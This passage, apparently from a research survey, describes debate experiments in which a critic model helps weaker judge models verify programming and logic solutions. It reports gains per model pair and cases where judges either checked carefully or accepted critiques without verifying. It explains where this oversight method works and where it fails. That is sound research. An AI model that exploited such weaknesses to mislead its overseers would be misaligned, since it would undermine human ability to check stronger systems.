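*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* gives the fullest explanation of why some judges benefit. A strong model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy of that model, the critic, agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker judge sees the problem, the whole solution and the critique, and decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

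The researchers also examined samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had worked through the solutions themselves. The gains below are in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

| Debater / judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge did its own check, no critic | Judge did its own check, debate |
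|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B, code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B, code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the judges kept checking when a critic was present. In the other two pairs, they checked less and tended to summarise the critique as if it were testimony. But the critic there was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain from listening. Reduced checking and a critic with no advantage always occurred together, and five pairs are too few to tell which explains why debate didn't help.

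Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, describe a case from the same experiments in which a check exposed an error. A program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number *s*. The proposed solution rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge tested *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

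In another case, the critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge dismissed the objection because it believed the code handled that case separately, even though the code it was shown had no such line.

A judge that sees only quotations can't make this kind of check. It can confirm that a quoted sentence exists and consider whether it supports the answer, but it can't look for a passage that neither side has quoted. In the code and logic experiments, the critic's opening message gave almost all the benefit, and later rounds changed few verdicts. Later rounds may matter more in a debate about a hidden text, because they can bring new evidence. But Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges did best after one or two rounds, perhaps because honest debaters often failed to use the extra turns to quote the decisive passage.
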